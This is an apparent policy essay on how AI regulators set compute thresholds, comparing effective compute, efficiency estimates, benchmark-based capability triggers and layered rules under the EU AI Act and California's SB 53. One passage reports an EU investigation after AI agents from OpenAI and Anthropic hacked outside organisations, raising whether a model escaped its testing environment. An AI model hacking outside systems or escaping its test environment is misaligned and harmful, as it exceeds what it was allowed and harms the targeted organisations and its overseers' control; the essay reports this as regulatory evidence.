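In 2025, Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind raised a more basic objection, which better drafting cannot resolve. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining used 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a better model. Developers have since come to rely on methods that add much more capability per operation than pretraining does.

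The essay's main example is OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that Epoch AI believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o with less than 10 per cent more compute. The score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 per cent, though part of the gain came from letting the model think for longer when it answers. Epoch AI thinks that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed little. Distillation can also produce a capable model with little additional compute. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Tools such as web search can improve a finished model without further training.

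The Commission's rules partly address this objection by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating private synthetic data in full. However, they weight every operation equally and exclude the compute used to train teacher models and reward models.

Epoch AI still wants to use compute, which has practical advantages, and expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models that use the most of it. Erben and colleagues agree that the link between compute and capability has weakened, and would use the threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission can designate a smaller model that turns out to be unusually capable.

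These replies work as long as the most capable models also have the largest totals. They are less convincing for a student like the one in the example, which may nearly match a frontier teacher while reporting a tenth of the teacher's compute. Lowering the threshold every year or so could keep pace with steady improvements in pretraining. But Epoch AI doubts that this would be enough while the kinds of training are changing, because nobody yet knows how much capability an operation adds at each stage.

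## Adjusting the count for better training methods

A raw count gives an operation performed in 2020 the same weight as one performed in 2026, although developers now get much more out of each operation. They have better model designs, better training recipes and better text to train on. Effective compute corrects for this. It is the number of operations that a reference method would have needed to reach the same result:

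**effective compute = efficiency factor × training compute**

The efficiency factor is how many times more operations the reference method needs. Suppose the developer of the example run uses a method three times as efficient as the reference. The effective compute is then

**3 × 9 × 10²⁴ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations**

The raw count is below the EU threshold, but training an equally good model with the reference method would have taken almost three times the threshold.

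Engineers also sometimes use "effective compute" to mean the operations that hardware actually delivers, rather than its theoretical peak. Version A's chips could have performed 2.25 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed but delivered 9 × 10²⁴, so in this sense the effective compute is the raw count. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the term for the amount of research that a stock of chips can do by running AI models, measured as a number of human researchers. A law that used the term without defining it would invite disputes over which number to report.

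### Estimating the efficiency factor

One way to find the factor is to compare methods at equal loss. A developer trains models of different sizes with the reference method and fits a scaling law to the results. It then trains a model with the new method and uses the scaling law to estimate how much compute the reference method would need to reach the same loss. Dividing that amount by the compute the new model used gives the factor.

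Small errors in the measured loss produce much larger errors in effective compute. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a method three times as efficient lowers the loss by only about 5 per cent for the same compute. If the measured loss is off by 1 per cent, the factor could be anything from 2.5 to 3.7, and the effective compute of the example run anything from 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁵. Loss also depends on the test text, so two companies' figures are comparable only if both used the same text.

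The alternative is to compare models at equal benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then assumed that

**capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b***

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the training method. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *e* to the power Δ*b*/*k*. Ho and colleagues found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year and *k* averaged 0.168, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 6 each year.

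The weak point is *k*, because there was enough data to estimate it for only three families of models, all from Meta and with four models each. The first LLaMA family implies that methods improve fivefold a year, LLaMA 2 implies fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. If the example run kept pace with the trend and the reference method was a year old, the run's effective compute would be 4.5 × 10²⁵, 3.6 × 10²⁵ or 1.8 × 10²⁶, depending on the family used to fit the line. The last figure is above California's threshold of 10²⁶, and the other two are well below it.

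### How fast methods have improved

In 2024, an earlier team led by Ho produced the best-known estimate by comparing hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The team found that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient over the period, or close to three times as efficient each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites this work, giving a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

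That estimate assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, which is untrue. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a member of the 2024 team, says that correcting the assumption might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Later estimates are mostly higher. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models and separated the gains that all developers shared from those specific to one company or model. Between the earliest models in the data (2022–23) and the latest (2024–25), shared gains cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 on MMLU-Pro and 11 on a set of hard mathematics problems.

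The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, published much larger estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level on an index of ten benchmarks. That compute fell by a factor of 16 per year at the median level and by a factor of 57 in a weighted average of the levels. The method is very noisy. The yearly factor was about 9 at one level and 210 at the next one up.

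MIRI's figures also describe catching up, which is easier than leading because a follower can train on the leader's outputs and already knows that the goal is achievable. In the LessWrong comments on the article, a critic added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that many of them use more computation on each answer, which a training count leaves out. The article's forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

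| Estimate | Basis of comparison | Gain per year | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 team | Loss, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 2–6× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Two benchmarks, shared gains only | About 3.5× | 4.4× on mathematics |
| MIRI | Index of ten benchmarks, catching up | 16× or 57× | 2–200× for its forecast of 20× |
| Epoch AI | Judgement, including training after pretraining | 10× | 2–50× |

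(The yearly rates for Mertens and colleagues assume about 1.6 years between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last.)

Training methods are improving quickly, but the rate is too uncertain to write into a law. Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval includes both a doubling of efficiency each year and a 50-fold annual increase. Over two years, the first rate would make methods 4 times as efficient, and the second 2,500 times.

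### Gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates apply the same efficiency factor to small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small language models of two designs, the transformer and the LSTM, which transformers replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run.

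Most of the other improvements that the researchers tested gave small gains, usually less than a factor of two, that barely changed with scale. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate effects gives a combined gain over the LSTM of a factor of 21.7, but a model with all of them achieved a factor of 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the scale of 2023. They estimate that methods improved 3,360-fold at that scale from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, but less than a hundredfold for small runs. Most of the large-scale gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training text.

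The extrapolation is long, since the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, as Epoch AI points out. Epoch AI also thinks that better data, which the experiments did not test, explains much of the progress. Still, the basic finding is plausible, and it undermines the formula for effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls a simple product of efficiency and compute misspecified for this reason, but adds that developers may have found methods suited to large runs *because* they were scaling up. A developer that measured its factor on a small test run could unintentionally understate the effective compute of the full run.

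Because efficiency gains can depend on scale, the choice of reference method also affects the measured rate of improvement, not just the units. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Compared with LSTMs, the methods appear to improve by 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. Compared with ordinary dense transformers, they show no improvement, because they remain twice as efficient throughout.

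### Effective compute in company safety policies

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their models. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. OpenAI (2023) set the interval at a twofold increase in the first version of its Preparedness Framework.

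With a fourfold interval, a developer that had tested the model from the example run at 2.7 × 10²⁵ would test again at 1.08 × 10²⁶. It would reach that count with 3.6 × 10²⁵ actual operations if its method stayed the same, or with 1.8 × 10²⁵ if the method became twice as efficient. In the second case, a trigger based on the raw count would lead to a test much later.

Anthropic's policy also included a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model which passed its tests would still be below the danger level after considerable further scaling. The buffer mattered because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict this confidently (Anthropic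 2026). A regulator would have little chance of predicting the effect of a sixfold increase if the company that trained the model could not.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The introduction to the July 2026 version lists the main parts as recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. The thresholds in the recommendations describe what a model can do. Effective compute still appears in a footnote, where it measures the pace of progress across the whole field and does not determine when to test a model. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal period, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and progress at double the rate would make it 81-fold.

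OpenAI has moved in the same direction. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, applies to new or updated deployments that might plausibly reach a capability threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with legal requirements, does use the law's compute thresholds, but notes that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A finding about a model's hacking ability prompted the rewrite, not the amount of compute behind the model.

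### Effective compute as a legal trigger

If a company uses the factor only for its own testing, a mistake does limited harm because the company tests a model a little too early or too late. If a law used the factor, the same mistake would decide whether a developer has any duties under it.

The law would first have to name a reference model. The example run trains an ordinary dense transformer, so compared with a current model of that type, its factor is about 1 and its effective compute is about 9 × 10²⁴. Compared with an LSTM from 2012, its factor would be well over 1,000 by Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, and its effective compute would be around 10²⁸ or more. A regulator could pair the older reference with a higher threshold, but no single conversion would make the two measures agree for runs of all sizes, because the gap between them widens as runs grow.

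The reference also needs a date. If methods improve threefold a year and the example run uses current ones, its effective compute is 2.7 × 10²⁵ against last year's methods and 8.1 × 10²⁵ against those from two years ago. Every time the regulator updated the reference, the figures for all existing models would change. A model can also improve after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning, better prompting and similar techniques can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At the low end, the example run's effective compute would rise from 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.35 × 10²⁶ with hardly any additional operations, which would put it over California's threshold.

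Effective compute also depends on the choice of test. Using the shared gains that Mertens and colleagues found, the example run would have an effective compute of 6.8 × 10²⁵ by the general test and 9.9 × 10²⁵ by the mathematical one. Heim and Koessler point out that a measure tied to loss is little better than the raw count as an indicator of danger. They add that benchmarks are closer to what regulators care about, but developers can game them.

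Calculating the factor also requires the reference models' loss curves, the new model's results and detailed information about how the developer trained it. Usually only the developer has all of this. It would therefore be calculating the number that determines its own obligations. It would also choose the reference runs and test conditions, and either choice could change the result by more than the 30 per cent the Commission allows for a raw count. Heim and Koessler add that publishing the figure next to the raw count could reveal how far a company's methods have advanced, which might intensify competition.

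A regulator could publish one factor for the whole industry instead of having developers calculate their own. This would be easy to apply, but the factor wouldn't reflect how any individual model was trained. Multiplying every count by three has the same effect as cutting the threshold to a third. A single factor would also fit most models badly. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even within a company, after allowing for release dates, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

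To calculate effective compute, a regulator can therefore use either an individual factor, which it cannot easily check, or a common factor, which has the same effect as changing the threshold. If only the common factor is practical, it is simpler to leave the count alone and change the threshold openly.

### A simple count with regular revision

Heim and Koessler reach much the same conclusion. They think effective compute is promising, rate it slightly above the raw count as a guide to risk, and expect it to need less frequent updating. They still advise regulators not to use it for now, because it is harder to measure and depends on how the model performs, which a developer can only forecast before training.

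They would instead keep the raw count and revise the threshold. Better methods are a reason to lower it, since a given number of operations produces a more capable model each year. But they treat the rate of improvement as an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because other changes can be reasons to raise it. Researchers may find that models of a certain size are less dangerous than they feared, or society may get better at defending itself against misuse. Better methods also bring dangerous abilities within reach of smaller organisations, so lowering the threshold at the same rate would place duties on more and more start-ups and universities.

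The AI Act also lists "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to amend the threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect this is a misunderstanding, because making an operation cheaper does not increase what it contributes to a model.

This approach depends on regulators actually carrying out the revisions. Heim and Koessler wanted a review at least every couple of months. The EU's threshold is still the 10²⁵ that negotiators agreed in December 2023, although the Commission has the power to change it. The table shows how many operations it would take in December 2026 to match a model that needed 10²⁵ three years earlier:

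| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over three years | Operations needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 9× | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× (Ho's 2024 team) | 27× | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 10× (Epoch AI) | 1,000× | 10²² |

Even by the slowest of these estimates, a developer could now match the models that the EU had in mind in 2023 and stay far below the threshold. Observed results are also consistent with a large drop in the compute required. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute any major developer needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, probably in large part because some small models learned from bigger ones.

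Those who worry most about this drift want much lower limits. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². MIRI set the limits below the compute used to train the best existing models, partly because an agreement might take one or two years to come into force and methods would keep improving in the meantime. The proposal would also slow the drift by restricting research into better methods. Without such restrictions, lower thresholds only delay the problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulation based on compute would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip.

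Whether the drift is a defect depends on the threshold's purpose. If the threshold is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, it has to fall roughly as fast as methods improve, and 10²⁵ is already much too high for that. If it is meant to cover the most advanced models of the day, it has to rise with the largest training runs. The AI Act suggests the second purpose, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues also recommend the second, since tracking a fixed level of ability gets harder as methods change.

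A raw count also suits the second aim better. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the top models in their data to compute, and find that methods mattered far more for small models than for the top ones. But their data end in early 2025, before developers had shifted so much of their effort to reinforcement learning.

### How many models a fixed threshold catches

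A fixed threshold will cover more models every year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the total compute developers would use for AI, assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

| | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
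|---|---|---|
| Public models in April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 165 | 81 |
| 90 per cent interval | 103–306 | 45–148 |

These counts include models released anywhere in the world, so they are not a forecast of how many the EU will regulate. Some developers will not offer their models in the EU, and some models may not be general-purpose. On the other hand, the database behind the forecast includes only notable models.

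It is too early to check the forecast against a complete count for 2026. The database runs some months behind releases, which is why Kumar and Manning left even 2024 out of the data they fitted. The largest runs offer a rough comparison. The largest model of 2023 in their data, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and EconoTimes put the leading models of November 2026 at roughly 10²⁷. That is growth of about 2.7 times a year, slower than the 4.1 times a year that the median forecast assumes for AI compute as a whole. This doesn't show that the forecast is too high, because if total spending grew as expected and the largest run took a smaller share of it, there would be room for more models just below the largest.

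If the forecast is about right, the EU's threshold will soon no longer distinguish frontier models from others. By April 2025, the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP already exceeded the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues would single out.

### A threshold relative to the largest run

The threshold could instead adjust automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35. The number stays fairly stable because the threshold rises as the largest training run grows, and it happens to match what Erben and colleagues recommend.

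A relative threshold rises as the largest runs grow, so it can stop covering a run of a given size even as better training methods make the resulting model more capable. In 2023, a tenth of the largest run was about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the example run would have been covered. With the largest runs at 10²⁷, the threshold would be 10²⁶, far above the example run. One company could also release its competitors from their duties by training a much larger model, even though the competitors' models would be no safer.

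Developers would also find the rule hard to plan around. They need to know before training whether they will be covered, and that would depend on the size of a rival's run, which the rival may keep secret. A regulator that receives compute reports could solve this by announcing a figure once a year, based on the largest reported run, and applying it to all runs that start in the following twelve months. It could keep a fixed minimum for lighter duties, such as notification, so that it can still track models that fall behind the frontier. Someone would still have to decide how fast to lower that minimum as methods improve.

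## Triggers based on what a model can do

A capability-based trigger imposes a legal duty when a model shows a stated ability or reaches a stated test score, so applying it doesn't require counting operations. For example, a law might require a safety report from any developer whose model correctly answers 60 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions.

A workable rule needs a test, a pass mark, elicitation rules and a date of measurement. Elicitation rules govern how testers draw out the model's ability. They set the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and how long it may work on each answer. The date is needed because developers keep changing models after release.

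Most of the difficulties with counting then disappear. The three versions of the example run train models of the same size on the same text, so the models should score nearly the same, as NVIDIA's 4-bit and 8-bit models did on MMLU-Pro. If a shorter format made a model worse, the model's score would fall, so regulators wouldn't need a conversion formula.

### From harm to a test score

The argument for such a trigger has three premises:

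1. Lawmakers want to prevent harm, and compute interests them only as a sign of it.
2. The harm a model can do depends on its abilities.
3. Testers can measure those abilities reliably.

If all three hold, a duty should begin at a test result and regulators can ignore the hardware.

The EU's AI Act fits the premise about harm, since it uses compute only to presume that a model has high-impact capabilities. The link between ability and harm is looser. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a developer of language models, argues that risk also depends on the training data, on where people use the model and on the developer's safety work. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, compares two models trained with the same number of operations, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike.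 But so would most capability tests, because a model that refuses dangerous requests can still be good at mathematics. (Hooker headed Cohere's research lab at the time, and the policy paper draws on her essay, so these are not two independent opinions.)

Harm also depends on how many people use a model. A study for the Joint Research Centre proposes treating the number of users as a sign of systemic risk in its own right, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*.

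A model's capability is a better guide to some harms than to others. A person who wants help with a cyberattack needs a capable model, and one such user is enough to cause harm. But a mediocre chatbot with 100 million users can mislead a lot of people.

### Hooker's critique and the reply

Hooker wrote one of the most detailed attacks on compute thresholds. Much of her evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because they compare models by parameters rather than operations. A small model trained on a lot of text can take as much compute as a larger one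 trained on little.

Her argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws forecast a model's loss fairly well, but many specific abilities improve erratically as models grow, so nobody can predict which dangers will appear at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, used six times that amount without presenting a clearly different risk from earlier models. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

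Hooker thinks fixed cutoffs suit quantities that hardly change, such as birth weight. For AI she prefers a cutoff that moves with the field, like the EU's poverty line at 60 per cent of median income. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. The result would depend heavily on which models were ranked. If the ranking included 10,000 small variants published by hobbyists, the top 5 per cent would be 500 models, most of them harmless.

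Erben and colleagues answer each of her objections. They accept that small models will catch up with larger ones, but reply that the Commission can designate a small model individually, so the threshold does not have to cover it. They agree that regulators should explain their numbers, and would choose a threshold by how many models it covers, which is why they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. They would adjust the threshold as data and methods improve, and review it continually to keep up with the pace of change.

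These replies rely heavily on designation. A tenfold higher threshold would leave more capable models below it, and the Commission would have to find each one. The reply about measurement is also weak. Hooker complained that the rules did not explain how to treat number formats and new model designs. Erben and colleagues respond that chip-based estimates are reliable for any design or format, but if an official used the wrong peak for version B of the example run, the estimate would be off by a factor of two. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 have since addressed part of Hooker's complaint by telling providers to count all operations equally.

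### Ability that comes from inference

A training count also misses what a model gains from extra computation when it answers. The model from the example run uses 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴. If a user lets it reason for 10,000 tokens and make 100 attempts, the total is

**2 × 10¹¹ × 10,000 × 100 = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations**

This is a thousand times as much work on the question, and the training count is still 9 × 10²⁴.

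*Beyond Training* uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate how large this effect could be. An ability might take 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or try repeatedly. Longer reasoning and repeated attempts do reduce the training compute needed for an ability, even though these figures are invented. The paper adds that software which gives a model tools and a lasting memory can turn a modest model into a powerful agent. Hooker similarly points out that long contexts and search let a user give a model whole books, or connect it to current information, with almost no extra training compute.

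Erben and colleagues consider such techniques outside the scope of thresholds for model developers because other companies apply them later. This is only partly true, since the developer of a reasoning model trains it to reason at length and often limits how long customers can let it reason.

A capability test can account for inference only if the rules set a budget for it. A low budget understates what a determined user could get from the model, and a high one makes the test expensive. The right budget also changes over time, because computation gets cheaper and the same money buys longer reasoning each year. A regulator could require results at two or three budgets, which would show whether the score was still rising at the highest one.

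### Designation and rebuttal in the EU

Capability is already the legal criterion in the EU, and compute is only evidence for it. Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk on either of two grounds. Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Point (b) covers models that the Commission decides have equivalent capabilities or impact.

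The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, compute, the kinds of input and output, and benchmark results. The estimated cost, duration or energy use of training can be used instead of an operation count. The Annex also covers reach, and a high impact on the market is presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Recital 113 envisages designation where a provider has failed to notify the Commission, or where nobody had known that the model qualified.

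The duty to notify applies to any model that meets point (a), not just to those above 10²⁵ operations. Read literally, it requires a provider whose model has high-impact capabilities to notify the Commission even if training the model took only 10²⁴ operations. But without an official test for those capabilities, the provider has no reliable way to know that the duty applies.

A provider above the threshold can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject arguments that lack sufficient support. Erben and colleagues observe that this route is hard to use because a provider that notifies before training has no model to test. It can only compare the planned design with existing models. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider whose model has been designated can request a reassessment, but only six months or more after the designation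 and for detailed reasons that have arisen since. Test results on the finished model are more useful at that stage, if they are new.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) described an EU investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. The dispute concerns what the models did and whether the Act covers a model that escapes its testing environment, not how many operations were used to train them. Such incidents are useful evidence for a capability-based rule, because breaking into a real organisation demonstrates the ability more convincingly than a test can.

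### One score from several benchmarks

Article 51 refers to benchmarks without naming any. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, suggests combining several benchmarks into one score and comparing it with the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses.

They propose six benchmarks and use four of them to demonstrate the method on 33 models. The four are MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH level 5 (difficult mathematics), and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The other two test models as agents on longer software and machine-learning tasks.

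The calculation starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researchers first rescale the columns so that each has the same average and spread. They then use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this sum can serve as a measure of general ability. It captured 69 per cent of the variation in the table. The formula takes each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the benchmark's weight, adds up the products and subtracts 5.25. For DeepSeek-V3, the products are:

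| Benchmark | Weight | DeepSeek-V3's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.763 | 1.98 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.551 | 1.80 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.662 | 1.52 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.884 | 1.75 |

The products add up to about 7.06, so the score is 1.81, or 1.83 with unrounded weights. The reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 0.99, so DeepSeek-V3 would count as having high-impact capabilities.

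Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest screening in steps, so that weak models don't have to be put through every test. The first step drops models that score below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro. The next drops models below "40% and 45% respectively" on GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5. The wording doesn't make clear whether a model is dropped for failing either test or only for failing both. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 35.9 and 45.2 per cent, so it would fail the first and narrowly pass the second. A legal text would have to be clearer, although Llama's full score of 0.52 is well below GPT-4o's in any case.

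The researchers tested the method's robustness by adding random errors to the results, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark. The ranking of the 33 models barely changed. For a legal trigger, however, the full ranking matters less than the scores near the cutoff, where a capability trigger has a grey zone just as a compute threshold does. According to the formula, independent errors of that size would typically shift a model's score by about 0.13. Mistral Large was only 0.05 below GPT-4o, and Qwen2.5-72B was 0.12 above it, so either could have ended up on the other side.

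### Where test scores mislead

The most basic weakness of these triggers is that they come late. Erben and colleagues estimate that training a leading model takes two to four months, and a regulator that relied on tests alone would hear nothing until the end. They suggest that developers notify the regulator when they commit the chips, report more fully after training, and report again when the model is final. Regulators could also ask developers to predict a model's test results in advance. A developer whose predictions are badly wrong evidently does not understand what it is building and might deserve closer supervision.

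Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score, because it can no longer separate them. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97 per cent on HumanEval, and the researchers thought the test might have become saturated by May 2025. They chose GPT-4o as the reference model in February 2025, but by July they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. They recommend revising the benchmarks, the cutoff and the test instructions every six months. A regulator following that schedule from February 2025 would have had to make three revisions by now.

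Testing conditions can affect a score more than the model does. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came 31st of the 33 models, while DeepSeek-V3 came fifth. R1 kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer, and got only 7 per cent on GPQA-diamond. Under a law that used this table, a setting in the test software would have exempted the developer's stronger model. Errors can also inflate a score. Llama 2 7B, a small, old model, supposedly got 73 per cent on the hardest mathematics questions, far above GPT-4o's 48. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the table as a proof of concept with known failures, so these errors don't discredit the method, but an official version would have to set the testing conditions carefully.

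The researchers propose a standard protocol. For the four question-and-answer tests, the model gets no worked examples and reasons step by step. On three of these tests, it goes through all the questions three times so that testers can average the results. The regulator could also publish the software. Tests of agents are harder to standardise because the result depends on the tools around the model, and the researchers specify only a minimum set.

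A model may also score below its ability, either because the testers failed to draw that ability out or because the developer wanted a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers to train on the test questions to raise or lower the result, and would let the regulator's own result override the developer's if it is substantially better. They also expect reputation to discourage deliberately low scores, since customers avoid models that score poorly. Reputation gives little protection if the developer uses the model only internally or advertises better results from other tests. Secret test questions are a better safeguard, although developers then cannot check their own position in advance.

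Independent evaluators could reduce the conflict of interest. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* concerns a workshop the AI Office held on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be. The Commission's *Call for participants* also sought experts' advice on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. Outside evaluators still need enough access, time and computing power to elicit what the model can do, or their low scores will be no more reliable than the developer's.

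Combining benchmarks into an index makes it harder to manipulate the result through one test, and removing any single benchmark hardly changed the ranking. But if all the tests share a fault, so does the index. The European Commission (2025) reported on its researchers' review of about 110 studies that identify shortcomings in benchmarking. None of the six proposed tests measures how much a model can help with weapons or large-scale deception, so a high score shows general ability but not these specific dangers.

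A high score under controlled conditions is therefore much better evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that it lacks one. A model that fails a hard problem might solve it with a better prompt or a larger budget. So tests are more useful to the Commission when it wants to designate a small model than to a provider that wants to exempt a large one from its duties.

### Revenue and research spending

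A regulator could instead place duties on any AI developer whose revenue or research spending exceeds a set amount. The regulator would then not have to decide which computation belongs to which model, because the costs of a student model, its teacher, the discarded versions and the failed experiments all appear in the same company's accounts.

California already uses revenue as a second condition. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations has some duties under SB 53, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must publish a detailed safety framework. The revenue condition protects small firms, but it could also miss a new company that has raised billions from investors and has little revenue.

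A threshold based on research spending would catch that company earlier, but it is harder to define. A firm might use the same chips for research and for serving customers, and would have an incentive to report the cost as customer service. Erben and colleagues find similar problems with thresholds based on the cost of training one model. It is unclear whether to include salaries and experiments, and the price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. They equate 10²⁵ operations with roughly $7 million. At version A's efficiency and $2 per chip-hour, the same number of operations would cost $14 million.

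Company-level triggers suit duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting whistleblowers or securing its computers, but an official cannot use them to determine which of the company's models to test.

### Two models under layered rules

A layered rule uses an easy measurement to decide which models get a more demanding one. *Beyond Training* finds broad support in the literature for keeping compute thresholds as a pre-screen and adding other checks. How well this works depends on how the rule combines the layers. The hardest cases are models that rank differently on compute than on benchmarks.

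Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as many operations to train as DeepSeek-V3, yet DeepSeek-V3 beat it on all four benchmarks. The scores come from an imperfect table by Hobbhahn and colleagues, but both models' scores are much further from the cutoff than the typical error of 0.13.

| Rule | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁵ | Not covered (3.3 × 10²⁴) | Covered (3.8 × 10²⁵) |
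| Score of at least 0.99, GPT-4o's level | Covered (1.83) | Not covered (0.52) |
| Compute above 10²⁵, and then the score | Not covered, never tested | Not covered after testing |
| Compute above 10²⁴, and then the score | Covered | Not covered after testing |
| Either compute above 10²⁵ or the score | Covered | Covered |
| Company revenue above $500 million | Unclear, as DeepSeek does not publish its revenue | Covered |

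If regulators test only models above 10²⁵ operations and impose duties only on those that score well, neither Llama nor DeepSeek-V3 is covered. Llama is tested but doesn't score well enough, and DeepSeek-V3 is never tested because it falls below the threshold. If the threshold is too high, testing can't extend the law to the models below it.

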